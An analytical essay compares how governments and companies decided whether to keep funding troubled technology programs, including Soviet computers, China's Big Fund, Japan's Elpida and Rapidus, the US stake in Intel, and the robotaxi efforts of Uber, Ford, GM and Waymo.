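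Soviet users also lacked competing suppliers. An American customer who was unhappy with IBM could buy from Digital Equipment, which had installed almost 100,000 minicomputers by the end of 1981, but a Soviet factory that received an unreliable computer could not buy from another supplier. Soviet ministries competed over which products each would make, rather than for customers. The electronics ministry, which made the chips for another ministry's minicomputers, reportedly wanted to build minicomputers of its own. Because of secrecy, institutes duplicated one another's work without learning from it, so the country paid for parallel projects but lost much of their benefit.

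Copying also caused some of the delay, because engineers could not start until IBM had released the original. But designing more machines at home would not necessarily have closed the gap. The Soviet Union was even further behind in supercomputers, where its main project, Elbrus, was not a straightforward copy.

Weak manufacturing and a lack of competition seem to be the most important causes. The CIA thought the Soviet Union had enough computers for its high-priority projects and that ordinary users faced the shortages. It estimated that the Soviet Union had built five to ten Elbrus machines a year since 1979, about as many as the American company Cray sold of its much faster supercomputers. So the state could produce small numbers of a favored machine but struggled to supply thousands of reliable ones.

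Continued funding probably kept the lag from growing faster. If the Soviet Union had closed the program in 1973, it would still have had poor metals and no competing suppliers, and it would have had fewer computers. *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978) called the machines backward by Western standards but of considerable economic importance. But under the soft budget constraint, the money kept coming whether or not customers were satisfied, so nobody had to fix the quotas, the metals or the service.

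### Why one state stopped and the other did not

Both programs depended on the state, and if Sutherland was right about British AI, both were behind the Americans by a similar margin. But stopping the money would have caused more disruption in the Soviet Union. The Science Research Council could turn down AI proposals and fund other sciences instead, and few people outside a handful of laboratories would have noticed. The Soviet government had factories, ministries and five allied countries committed to the Unified System, and its economy needed computers of some kind.

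The comparison is also limited because Britain was cutting basic research while the Soviet Union was supplying its industry with equipment. Both states made mistakes, but Britain's was easier to correct. A few researchers had stayed at Edinburgh and started teaching undergraduates in the 1970s, so the department already had staff and undergraduate courses when Alvey's money arrived. To correct its mistake, the Soviet government would have had to change how its factories worked, and the CIA doubted that the Soviet bureaucracy could do that in the foreseeable future.

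## National chip programs in China, Japan and the United States

The Soviet Union never made good chips in large numbers. China had a similar weakness in the early 2010s, when its electronics industry imported most of its chips. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to build a domestic industry.

Chips receive more state support than any other part of Chinese AI. Developers of AI models get much less direct help, according to *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a report by MERICS, a German institute that studies China. The government concentrates on chips because factories are so expensive and American export controls limit what China can buy abroad.

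### How the Big Fund works

The Big Fund buys shares in chip companies, so unlike a grant-making agency, it can earn a profit and sell its stakes. Shuli Ren, a Bloomberg columnist, described the arrangement in the Taipei Times in 2022. The Ministry of Finance and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank put money into the first round but stayed out of investment decisions, like investors in a venture capital fund. The fund usually left its companies' managers alone. It provided 49% of the initial capital of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory for phones and storage drives, but did not control the company.

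The government has raised money for the fund three times. The amounts below come from *The Chip Big Fund is systematically divesting semiconductor holdings*, a 2026 policy briefing.

| Round | Year | Capital (billion yuan) | Intended focus |
|---|---|---:|---|
| First | 2014 | 138.7 | The whole industry, especially factories |
| Second | 2019 | 204.2 | Weak points in the supply chain |
| Third | 2024 | 344.0 | Equipment, materials and other technology China struggles to import |

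MERICS points out that, in practice, the second round also put a large share of its money into factories. *Beijing answers Biden's CHIPS Act with the $47.5 billion Big Fund III* (Gao, 2024) puts the first round at roughly 100 billion yuan and concludes that the second was more than twice as large. If the first round is instead put at 138.7 billion yuan, the increase was 47%.

The Ministry of Finance is the largest shareholder in the third round. Investment firms owned by the Beijing and Shenzhen governments also contributed. The Strategist's *China strengthens state direction in latest semiconductor-industry push* (2024) counts 19 shareholders, including China's five biggest banks, and calls the banks' involvement a major change from the earlier rounds. The money is meant to last until 2039.

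Provinces and cities copied the model with government guidance funds, state-backed investment funds that buy stakes in companies in favored industries. They hoped that a small official contribution would attract much more money from elsewhere. Ren gives the example of Hubei province, which put 40 billion yuan into a fund in 2015. The province wanted to turn this into 200 billion yuan for a group of smaller funds, which would then attract another 1 trillion yuan, about 25 times the province's contribution.

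Much of the additional money came from products that banks sold to savers and from local governments' financing companies, which had borrowed it. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, having several lenders makes bad projects easier to stop, but guidance funds probably weakened this effect. A bank that treated the government's stake as an endorsement had less reason to examine the project, since it could hope that the government would rescue its own investment.

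### HSMC, the plant that never made a chip

The best-known failure was a local project in which the Big Fund had no stake. In November 2017 a district government in Wuhan took 10% of a new company, Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC), which planned to spend about 128 billion yuan on factories for advanced chips. A private firm held the other 90%. Its owners had little experience in the industry and never paid in the capital they had promised.

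HSMC still looked credible for a while. It hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former senior executive of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chipmaker. In December 2019 it held a ceremony for the arrival of a machine from the Dutch company ASML for printing circuit patterns onto silicon. A few weeks later, it pledged the machine to a local bank as security for a 580 million yuan loan.

In July 2020 the district government reported that HSMC was short of money and that construction might stop. About 15 billion yuan had gone into the project by then. The district took over the company in November and, the following February, told the remaining staff to leave.

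China's central government responded in October 2020, when its planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, criticized companies that had entered the industry without experience, technology or skilled staff. The commission warned that anyone who supported such projects would be held responsible for serious losses. The central government did not cut its own spending on chips, and the Big Fund continued to invest its second round of money.

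HSMC had the kind of backer that Dewatripont and Maskin would expect to stop funding it. A single district could not pay for a 128-billion-yuan plant, and the central government chose not to. The project was also poorly screened, by district officials who knew little about chips rather than by the cautious expert committees that Qian and Xu described. The officials approved a plan that specialists would probably have rejected.

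### Tsinghua Unigroup's default

Tsinghua Unigroup was a much more serious failure, because it was YMTC's parent and one of the country's most important chip groups. Tsinghua University owned 51% of it, and a company controlled by Unigroup's chairman, Zhao Weiguo, owned the rest. Zhao bought companies quickly with borrowed money. At its peak, Ren writes, Unigroup had almost 300 billion yuan in assets and 286 subsidiaries, with net debt equal to 125% of its equity.

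In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay a 1.3 billion yuan bond. A Beijing court began a bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021. In July 2022 a group of investors led by two Chinese firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, took over and replaced Zhao. Investigators detained him that month. In 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence for corruption.

Unigroup's owners lost the company, but its chip businesses kept operating, and YMTC is still China's leading maker of flash memory. The authorities enforced a hard budget constraint on the parent while protecting the factories it had financed. This seems sensible, because YMTC's technology worked and the problem was its parent's debts. But it also gives anyone who runs a valuable chip factory in China good reason to expect the factory to survive its owner's mistakes.

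### The corruption cases and the third round

Zhao's detention was part of a wider investigation. By the summer of 2022, according to Ren, the authorities had detained at least three senior executives of the Big Fund, as well as Xiao Yaqing, the minister responsible for industrial policy. The fund's former general manager, Ding Wenwu, and another former leader, Lu Jun, were still awaiting trial in early 2026.

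Gao reports that China's leaders were also frustrated that years of investment had not produced chips that could replace American ones. In 2022 they faced both this disappointment and a corruption scandal, and they could have treated either as a reason to close the fund.

They instead created the third round in May 2024, with 69% more money than the second. Its president is Zhang Xin, a former senior inspector at the industry ministry. The Strategist describes its structure as more centralized, probably to prevent another scandal. The managers are also supposed to be more selective. Chinese investors expect the third round to focus on "chokepoints", such as materials and manufacturing equipment, and to leave established parts of the industry to the market.

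US export controls also help explain the increase. In October 2022 the United States had severely restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. Without those restrictions, Chinese leaders might have concluded that it was cheaper to keep buying foreign chips. Because the controls removed that option, the leaders could treat poor results as a reason to spend more.

Beijing has meanwhile been harder on local programs. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, found that the government was merging guidance funds and cutting wasteful local subsidies while extending its industrial policy to many more sectors. The Chamber represents companies that compete with Chinese ones and has an interest in making Chinese policy look formidable, but the tighter control and continued support that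 the study describes match what happened to the Big Fund.

### Why officials hold on to failing plants

Local governments in China still own stakes in many weak chip companies. Mergers could combine these companies' engineers and equipment, but Caixin's *Local Losses Are a Price Worth Paying to Consolidate China’s Chip Industry* (2025) reports that negotiations tend to stall once state investors join them. Buyers want a price that reflects current conditions, and officials are reluctant to record a loss on a state asset.

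Suppose a city paid 1 billion yuan for its share of a chip plant and a buyer now offers 400 million. If the city sells, it will have to record a loss of 600 million yuan, and the official who signed the contract may have to explain the loss to investigators. If the city waits, it doesn't have to record a loss yet, so the official has a reason to refuse the offer even though waiting a year will probably cost the public another 100 million yuan.

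Guriev described this behavior in failing state-owned firms. Unlike Dewatripont and Maskin's funder, the city loses money by waiting, and only the official gains.

After HSMC, the planning agency warned officials that they could be punished for losses. This should make them more careful about starting projects, but it may also have made them more likely to hide the losses they already have. Caixin's article proposes allowing limited write-downs for projects that officials started in good faith, and using auctions to set a fair price. Officials could then show that the market had determined the loss rather than a private deal.

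### What the money bought

The Chinese government originally aimed for the country to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 and 70% by 2025, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Big Fund*. In 2020, factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied only about 16% of the country's chips by value.

The fund's biggest success is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a foundry, which makes chips that other companies have designed. It ranked second in the world by 2025 sales among companies that do only this, as 文 (2026), in *大赚28.5亿元！中芯国际，最新季度业绩公布*, reports. Its results for the third quarter of 2026 were strong. 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026) gives the main figures:

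| SMIC | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Revenue ($ billion) | 2.38 | 3.19 |
| Gross margin | 22.0% | 29.9% |
| Operating profit ($ million) | 351 | 710 |
| Share of capacity in use | 95.8% | 97.3% |

SMIC earned a profit even as its share price fell by about 13% in both September and October. The profit alone doesn't show that the state's spending was worthwhile. SMIC got 90.8% of its revenue from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Many of SMIC's Chinese customers have few alternatives because of American export controls, so some of the company's success comes from those controls and would have been harder to achieve in an open market.

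Most of SMIC's output seems to be older kinds of chip. 凤凰网 calculates that SMIC earned about $1,008 per wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips, with output converted to 8-inch wafers. A 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area, so this is equivalent to about $2,270 per 12-inch wafer. A 12-inch wafer of the most advanced chips sells for many times that. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, said AI had increased demand in the quarter, but the products he named were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which AI servers need but which don't do the main calculations.

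The most advanced processors are a much smaller and less certain business for China. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometers, with lower numbers for newer ones. When MERICS wrote its report in 2025, SMIC was the only Chinese company that could make 7-nanometer chips, which were several generations behind TSMC's. Chinese designers were competing for SMIC's limited capacity, and as much as 70% of it went to Huawei, China's leading AI chip developer. Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while the American company Nvidia sold more than 1 million of a model it had weakened to comply with export controls.

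Those sales figures are old, and demand for Chinese designs has grown since. VeriSilicon, which designs custom chips for other companies, won 15.1 billion yuan in new orders between January and mid-August 2026, about 90% of them for AI computing (黄, 2026, *芯原股份，遭国家大基金减持！*). It still lost 612 million yuan in the first half of the year. SMIC does not publish yields (the share of chips on a wafer that work) for its most advanced products, and outside estimates differ too much to show how cheaply it can make them.

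The state's money helped create two competitive memory chip makers, YMTC and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), neither of which existed when the Big Fund began. YMTC makes flash memory that foreign companies take seriously. CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, and reported a world market share of about 4% for the second quarter of 2025 when it applied to go public later that year. High-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that AI processors need, was still a bottleneck for Chinese AI chips when MERICS wrote.

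The Big Fund missed its targets but built an industry. The Soviet Union's Unified System also supplied computers that the country needed. Unlike Soviet factories, however, SMIC has had to satisfy customers who could refuse faulty chips and could often buy older types of chip from someone else.

### The fund starts to sell

The Big Fund has been selling shares in some of its older investments. In early 2026 it planned to sell up to 2% of Anlogic, a loss-making chip designer in which it held 5.73%, and up to 3% of a Shanghai silicon-wafer company in which it held 15.49%. It had also cut its stake in Telink Semiconductor from 6.93% to 5.97%. In September it announced plans to sell up to 1% of Empyrean, which makes chip-design software, according to 第一财经's *华大九天：国家集成电路产业投资基金拟减持不超1%股份* (2026).

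These sales show that the fund's managers want at least some of their money back, but the fund is still supporting chip companies. On 31 August 2026, for example, its first round sold VeriSilicon shares worth roughly 95 million yuan at the next day's price but kept shares worth about 5 billion. Meanwhile an investment vehicle belonging to the third round had put money into VeriSilicon's purchase of another chip company. Chinese investors quoted in the policy briefing on these sales say that the first two rounds have completed their mission, but the briefing goes too far when it presents the sales as the end of a decade of subsidies.

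In June 2026 the Big Fund exchanged one of its older holdings, a stake in an SMIC subsidiary in Beijing, to increase its stake in SMIC itself. The fund and four other investors together owned 49% of the subsidiary. SMIC bought them out with new shares worth 40.6 billion yuan, which made the fund its third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026, *China's Big Fund becomes SMIC's third-largest shareholder after record buyout*). The fund can sell listed shares much more easily than part of a factory, but accepting them also increased its exposure to China's most important chipmaker.

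The Big Fund seems to consider returns on individual companies, and it sells small parts of its holdings when prices are good. A funder indifferent to profit would have little reason to manage its holdings this carefully. There is much less evidence that returns affect how much the government gives the fund in total.

### SEMATECH, a program that gave up its subsidy

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales. Fourteen American companies responded in 1987 by founding SEMATECH, a research consortium in Texas. DARPA contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched it.

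SEMATECH first planned to develop manufacturing processes that all its members could use, but the members competed with one another and did not want to reveal their best methods. Within a few years the managers redirected most of the work toward American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, whose products every member needed to buy.

By 1993 American chipmakers had regained the lead in world sales. SEMATECH's board decided in 1994 to stop asking for federal money, and the funding ended in 1996 after the government had spent more than $800 million. The consortium continued on its members' contributions and later admitted foreign companies.

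SEMATECH's contribution to the recovery is uncertain, because American companies also benefited from a trade agreement with Japan and strong microprocessor sales, while South Korean companies took business from Japanese memory makers. The government subsidy ended in an unusual way. The members gave it up themselves, so officials did not have to defend a closure. The members had been paying half the cost and could afford the rest, which gave the government good evidence that they found the work useful. Several members had already left after deciding that it was no longer worth their money.

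### Elpida, the rescue that Japan did not repeat

Japan's memory makers had once led the world. In 1999 NEC and Hitachi combined their DRAM businesses to form Elpida, which later took over Mitsubishi Electric's. Elpida became Japan's only large DRAM producer.

DRAM chips from different companies are largely interchangeable, so prices fall sharply when factories make too many. Prices collapsed during the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2009 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the successor to MITI, approved a rescue of the Japanese DRAM maker Elpida Memory. The state-owned Development Bank of Japan bought ¥30 billion of Elpida's shares, and the government agreed to cover most of any loss. Banks lent about ¥100 billion more.

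Prices fell again in 2011, and the strong yen made Elpida's products expensive abroad. The company also had a large amount of debt due in the spring of 2012. In February it warned that it had not agreed on further support with METI, the Development Bank and its main commercial banks. It filed for bankruptcy protection on 27 February with debts of about ¥448 billion, in what was then the largest failure of a Japanese manufacturer.

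METI thus moved from a soft response, its first payment, to a hard one when it refused to arrange a second. The main problem was financial, since Elpida's engineers made competitive chips. Another rescue would have left the company exposed to the next fall in prices. Commercial banks also had to agree to any new plan, so METI could not have saved Elpida alone.

The American memory maker Micron bought Elpida in 2013 and kept its Hiroshima factory open. Japan therefore lost the company but kept the factory and much of its workforce, and METI has since given Micron large subsidies to expand there.

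### Rapidus

In 2022 METI began backing Rapidus, a far more ambitious company that plans to make 2-nanometer chips in Hokkaido using IBM technology. No Japanese company had made chips close to the leading generation for years. In June 2026 the government bought another ¥150 billion of shares, bringing its total support to ¥2.6 trillion, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is 48 times what the Fifth Generation project cost, without adjusting for inflation.

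Private investors have risked much less on Rapidus than the government has. Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026) reports that Rapidus had raised ¥424.95 billion in capital, including the state's latest purchase. Other shareholders can therefore have contributed at most about ¥275 billion, roughly a tenth of what the government has committed.

*Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) reported that Rapidus started a pilot line in April 2025 and by July 2026 had a prototype transistor of the required type, but no customer committed to buying in volume. In October it announced partnerships with 17 companies that would help customers design chips. Chips are designed for a particular factory, so switching manufacturers is risky. In *Japan’s $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (Okasaka and Nussey, 2026), an executive at one potential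 customer said that a company that moved its orders from TSMC might not be able to go back if Rapidus failed.

A more basic problem emerged in November, when unnamed insiders said that Rapidus could not yet make working SRAM, according to 东方财富网's *日本芯片初创Rapidus或无法如期量产 关键SRAM技术未能取得突破* (2026). SRAM is a small, very fast memory that sits next to the circuits doing the calculations, and processors contain hundreds of millions of cells of it. Rapidus had needed stable production by the summer to meet its schedule, so it was at least several months late. Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, noted that the company had shown it could make individual transistors, but that combining them into memory cells seemed considerably harder.

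Rapidus replied that its research was confidential and that it still expected to begin mass production between October 2027 and March 2028 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). On 3 December, Nikkei reported that only standard chips, for products such as cars and robots, would meet that date. The faster chips for AI data centers would follow in the year beginning April 2028 or later. Rapidus attributed the delay to customers' growing demands, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). That may be true, but problems with SRAM would also have delayed those chips.

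Japan's government has not said it will reduce its support for Rapidus. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi is counting on the company to revive the chip industry, and it does not plan to sell shares to the public until around March 2032. One official told Okasaka and Nussey that the outcome would not be clear for ten years and that "no one will be able to take responsibility". If so, Rapidus's supporters in government have little to lose personally by continuing, whereas stopping would mean accepting failure immediately.

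### The American stake in Intel

The United States had relied on grants and loans to support chipmakers. Its 2022 CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in grants, and Intel was one of the main recipients. But Intel lost almost $19 billion in 2024, and its foundry had struggled to attract large outside customers.

In August 2025 the Trump administration exchanged most of Intel's remaining grants for shares. According to Intel's announcement, the government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake, for $8.9 billion. Intel was already due all of this money under two earlier programs. The government also gave up its right to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant or to share in the resulting profits. It received no board seat and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters.

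The government's deal with Intel involved no new money, so it was not refinancing in the usual sense, but it did soften the conditions on Intel's grants. Before the deal, the government could withhold grants if Intel fell behind on its factories and could recover some of what it had paid. Afterward, it had released the cash and owned shares, so it could gain if Intel did well but had lost its simplest way to end its support.

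The terms also discourage Intel from leaving the foundry business. If Intel's ownership of its foundry falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share. At the price of $56.28 on 6 November 2026, that right would have been worth roughly $8 billion to the government, at other shareholders' expense. The government's priority was clearly to keep advanced manufacturing under American control, whereas a private investor might have welcomed the sale of a loss-making division.

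*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents that include Intel board minutes recording that the proposed terms were not attractive to the company. A Commerce Department lawyer had warned Intel not to treat the offer as a negotiation. A shareholder is suing the board for giving in to what he calls extortion, while Intel's lawyers say the directors did negotiate and obtained the immediate release of the grants. A judge will hear the case on 10 December 2026.

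So far the government's stake in Intel has been profitable on paper. Phillips (2026) calculates in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (a different Phillips from the historian of expert systems) that it was worth about $61 billion when Intel's shares peaked in June 2026 and about $24 billion on 6 November. The lower figure is still 2.75 times the purchase price. Phillips points out that Washington, unlike a household, can wait out such a fall because it doesn't need the shares to pay its bills. Most of the gain came from general enthusiasm for AI, so it is little evidence of whether Intel's foundry will succeed.

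### When governments stopped

The clearest difference between the programs that ended and those that continued is whether the country could get the product elsewhere. After Elpida's bankruptcy, Japanese companies could still buy DRAM from several suppliers, one of which took over the Hiroshima plant. SEMATECH's members could pay for their own research. But if SMIC closed, Chinese designers would have nowhere to make their most advanced processors. Intel calls itself the only American company that both develops and manufactures leading-edge processors in the United States. Japan fears that a Chinese move against Taiwan would cut off its supply from TSMC.

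HSMC does not fit this explanation. It promised the kind of advanced factory that China wanted most, but the authorities still let it fail. By 2020 it had no working technology and little money, and its closure did not reduce China's existing production. Governments seem to need some reason to believe that a project can succeed, although Japan's support for Rapidus suggests that a weak reason may be enough.

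Who has to agree to the next payment also matters. SEMATECH depended on its members' contributions, Elpida on its banks, and HSMC on a district that could not afford to finish the plant. The Chinese central government can create another round of the Big Fund by instructing institutions it already controls. This resembles the distinction Dewatripont and Maskin drew between a large funder and scattered ones. But only a few of these decisions were purely financial, and a sufficiently worried Japanese government might have rescued Elpida again whatever its banks wanted.

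Elpida and Rapidus offer the most informative contrast because the same ministry, METI, was responsible for both. By 2022, chip shortages and tension over Taiwan had given METI a stronger reason to fund chipmakers than it had ten years earlier. The two companies also reached different stages. METI refused to save Elpida only after one rescue had failed and a large debt was about to fall due. Rapidus has missed part of its schedule but has not yet had to repay a debt of that size or show that its factory can make money.

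## Private self-driving car programs, 2016–2026

Private funders of self-driving cars made decisions that differed as sharply as METI's on Elpida and Rapidus. Carmakers, ride-hailing companies and Google's parent, Alphabet, all funded the technology, and it was years late for all of them. Uber, Ford and General Motors (GM) gave up on driverless taxis between 2020 and 2024. Alphabet kept funding them, and by October 2026 its subsidiary Waymo was running driverless taxis in 15 American cities.

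### What companies promised for 2020

Engineers grade self-driving technology by level. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area, so a company can run it as a taxi there without paying a driver.

When Ford first invested in the start-up Argo AI, it planned to introduce Level 4 technology by 2021, according to Electrek (2022). GM said in 2017 that it would launch driverless taxis on a large scale in 2019. In 2018 Waymo announced that up to 20,000 electric Jaguars would join its fleet in the first two years of production, enough for perhaps a million rides a day.

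At the end of 2020, Waymo was the only company in the United States offering the public taxi rides with nobody in the driver's seat, and only in suburbs of Phoenix. It did not report on its first million miles without a driver until February 2023 (Waymo, 2023). About 75 typical American drivers together cover that distance in a year.

Removing the driver was much harder than building a car that drove well most of the time. Suppose a test car needs human help once every 10,000 miles. A passenger could ride in it for months without noticing a problem. But at the same rate, 1,000 driverless taxis, each driving 100 miles a day, would need help ten times a day.

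### Uber gives its unit away

Uber entered the field in 2015 by hiring dozens of researchers from Carnegie Mellon, where DARPA had paid for the Navlab vehicles. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was not watching the road. Uber stopped road tests for nine months but kept the program. A year after the accident, outside investors agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion.

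Uber was already losing billions of dollars a year when the pandemic cut demand for rides. In December 2020 it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up led by Chris Urmson, the former Carnegie Mellon and Google engineer. Uber received Aurora shares in the deal but also invested $400 million in the company. In effect, Uber paid to get rid of the unit's annual costs because it had no profitable business that could cover them.

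### Ford closes Argo AI

Argo began in 2017 with a $1 billion investment, and Ford and Volkswagen came to own it jointly (CUNY, 2022). They closed it in October 2022 after it failed to attract new investors. Ford wrote down its stake by $2.7 billion and as a result had a net loss of $827 million for the quarter (Lienert and White, 2022).

Ford generated $3.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter of 2022 and ended the quarter with nearly $50 billion in cash and available credit, according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Unlike the small first lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model, Ford could have made the next payment itself, so other investors' refusal to fund Argo mattered mainly as a warning about Argo's value.

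Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that companies had put more than $100 billion into Level 4 driving and nobody had found a profitable way to run it on a large scale. Ford expected that making a profit would take longer and cost more than it had thought. It also wanted the capacity to build 2 million electric vehicles a year by 2026, and it could sell Level 2 and Level 3 systems to its existing customers much sooner. Ford moved its self-driving spending to those systems and later hired about 550 former Argo employees to work on them.

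Ford made this decision for financial reasons, in response to a technical delay. Farley became chief executive more than three years after Ford first backed Argo, which probably made the loss easier to admit, much as new managers at DARPA could close their predecessors' projects. The safer-looking alternative did not go well either, and in December 2025 Ford announced charges of about $19.5 billion, mostly from scaling back its electric vehicles.

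### Cruise's accident and GM's decision

GM bought control of Cruise for $581 million in 2016, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. GM was increasing its investment in Cruise when Ford closed Argo. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) reported that GM had put in more than $10 billion by the end of 2024. That is about ten times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing, without adjusting for inflation.

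On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. The taxi's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Its normal response to a side impact was to pull over, so it drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath.

Cruise's dealings with regulators made the damage much worse. Three weeks after the dragging, California suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of withholding information about it. Cruise then stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

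For more than a year after the accident, GM executives insisted that they were committed to Cruise and that its taxis would return soon (Mathews, 2024). GM gave the company another $850 million in June 2024, but on 10 December it announced that it would stop funding the taxi service. It cited the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand, its own spending priorities (GM, 2024) and growing competition (Krisher, 2024).

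Some of that competition resulted from the accident. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, and Cruise had no driverless service for most of that time. The suspension therefore raised the cost of finishing the project and reduced the likely reward, but GM still had to decide whether that reward was worth waiting for.

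GM could have afforded to wait longer for a return on Cruise. Eight weeks after the accident, it announced a $10 billion share buyback, roughly the amount it had spent on Cruise in eight years. The accident probably made GM leave sooner, but the company had also come to prefer other uses for its money.

GM reduced and redirected its spending on self-driving technology rather than ending it. *General Motors to abandon loss-making Cruise robotaxi venture* (Mondal, 2024) reported that GM planned to cut Cruise's annual costs from $2 billion to $1 billion by mid-2025. The remaining engineers joined the group that develops Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system already available on more than 20 GM models. GM still described fully autonomous personal cars as its eventual aim.

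### How Alphabet paid for Waymo

Waymo began as a Google research project in 2009. Google had spent $1.1 billion on it by the end of 2015, according to a document from a later lawsuit, and no outsider invested until 2020. The table lists the main rounds of outside funding. Alphabet also contributed to all of them except the loan.

| Date | Amount ($ billion) | Form | Reported valuation ($ billion) |
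|---|---:|---|---:|
| 2020 | about 3 | Shares | not published |
| 2021 | 2.5 | Shares | about 30 |
| 2024 | 5.6 | Shares | over 45 |
| February 2026 | 16 | Shares | 126 |
| October 2026 | 5 | Loan | n/a |

Fortune (2026) gives the estimate of about $30 billion, and Travolution's *Waymo raises $16 billion to deploy its autonomous taxis* (2026) gives the size of the 2024 round. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet was to supply about $13 billion of the $16 billion round in 2026, although Waymo confirmed only that its parent had taken part. If the report is right, outside investors helped set the price but supplied less than a fifth of the money.

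The loan was Waymo's first debt. Dina (2026) reported in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* that Waymo first sought more than $3 billion and then borrowed $5 billion, at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark rate. That margin alone costs about $260 million a year. Lenders were willing to finance Waymo but charged it a risky borrower's rate.

### Waymo's service in 2026

*Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo had once expected to have that many Jaguars about five years earlier. *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来5倍* (Yicai, 2026) reports an interim target of 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks.

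Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) reported 15 million rides in 2025 and more than 400,000 a week in February 2026. Waymo was then operating in six metropolitan areas and preparing to enter more than 20 others that year. By late October it had reached 15 cities.

State data show that Waymo gave 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026, about 357,000 a week and 50% more than a year earlier. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that the company's cars also drove without passengers for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. They drove about 8.2 miles for each ride, while the average passenger traveled 4.25. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, though Waymo was also preparing new areas and recovering from a pause in freeway driving.

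The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the crashes that people would normally report to the police, per mile driven (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's cars crashed slightly more often than human drivers, though the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

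Waymo reports that over about 271 million miles through June 2026, its cars were in 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers. It puts the difference at 55 crashes, which implies about three instead of 58. The difference is large enough to show a real benefit on the roads where Waymo operates. It is much weaker evidence about deaths alone, which are rarer, or about places Waymo has not mapped. Federal regulators have also been investigating how its cars behave around school buses.

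Waymo has largely overcome the disappointment of 2020 technically, but not financially. Other Bets, the Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several smaller businesses, lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). The loss grew by $620 million in a year, while revenue grew by only 8%. Alphabet does not publish Waymo's results separately, so the other businesses may explain some of the slow growth.

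### Why Alphabet could wait

Alphabet was large enough to absorb the losses. Its operating income that quarter was $40.6 billion, and would have been only about 5% higher without the Other Bets loss. Cruise's losses were much larger relative to GM's profit. Cruise lost $2.7 billion in 2023, and without that loss GM's adjusted operating profit of $12.4 billion would have been about 22% higher.

The votes held by Alphabet's founders protected Waymo from shareholders who were less willing to wait. Larry Page and Sergey Brin own special shares that give them about 51% of the company's votes. In November 2022, weeks after Argo closed, the hedge fund TCI publicly urged Alphabet to cut Waymo's losses sharply and pointed to the competitors that had left the industry. TCI owned billions of dollars in Alphabet shares but could not force the change. Voting control allows owners to be patient but does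 not guarantee that they will be. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford, and the company still closed Argo.

Taking outside investment late also helped Waymo. Had it depended on venture capital from the start, it would have had to keep persuading new investors to fund it in the years when its cars carried hardly anyone. Alphabet funded it through those years, and most of the outside money came after paying customers had shown that the service worked.

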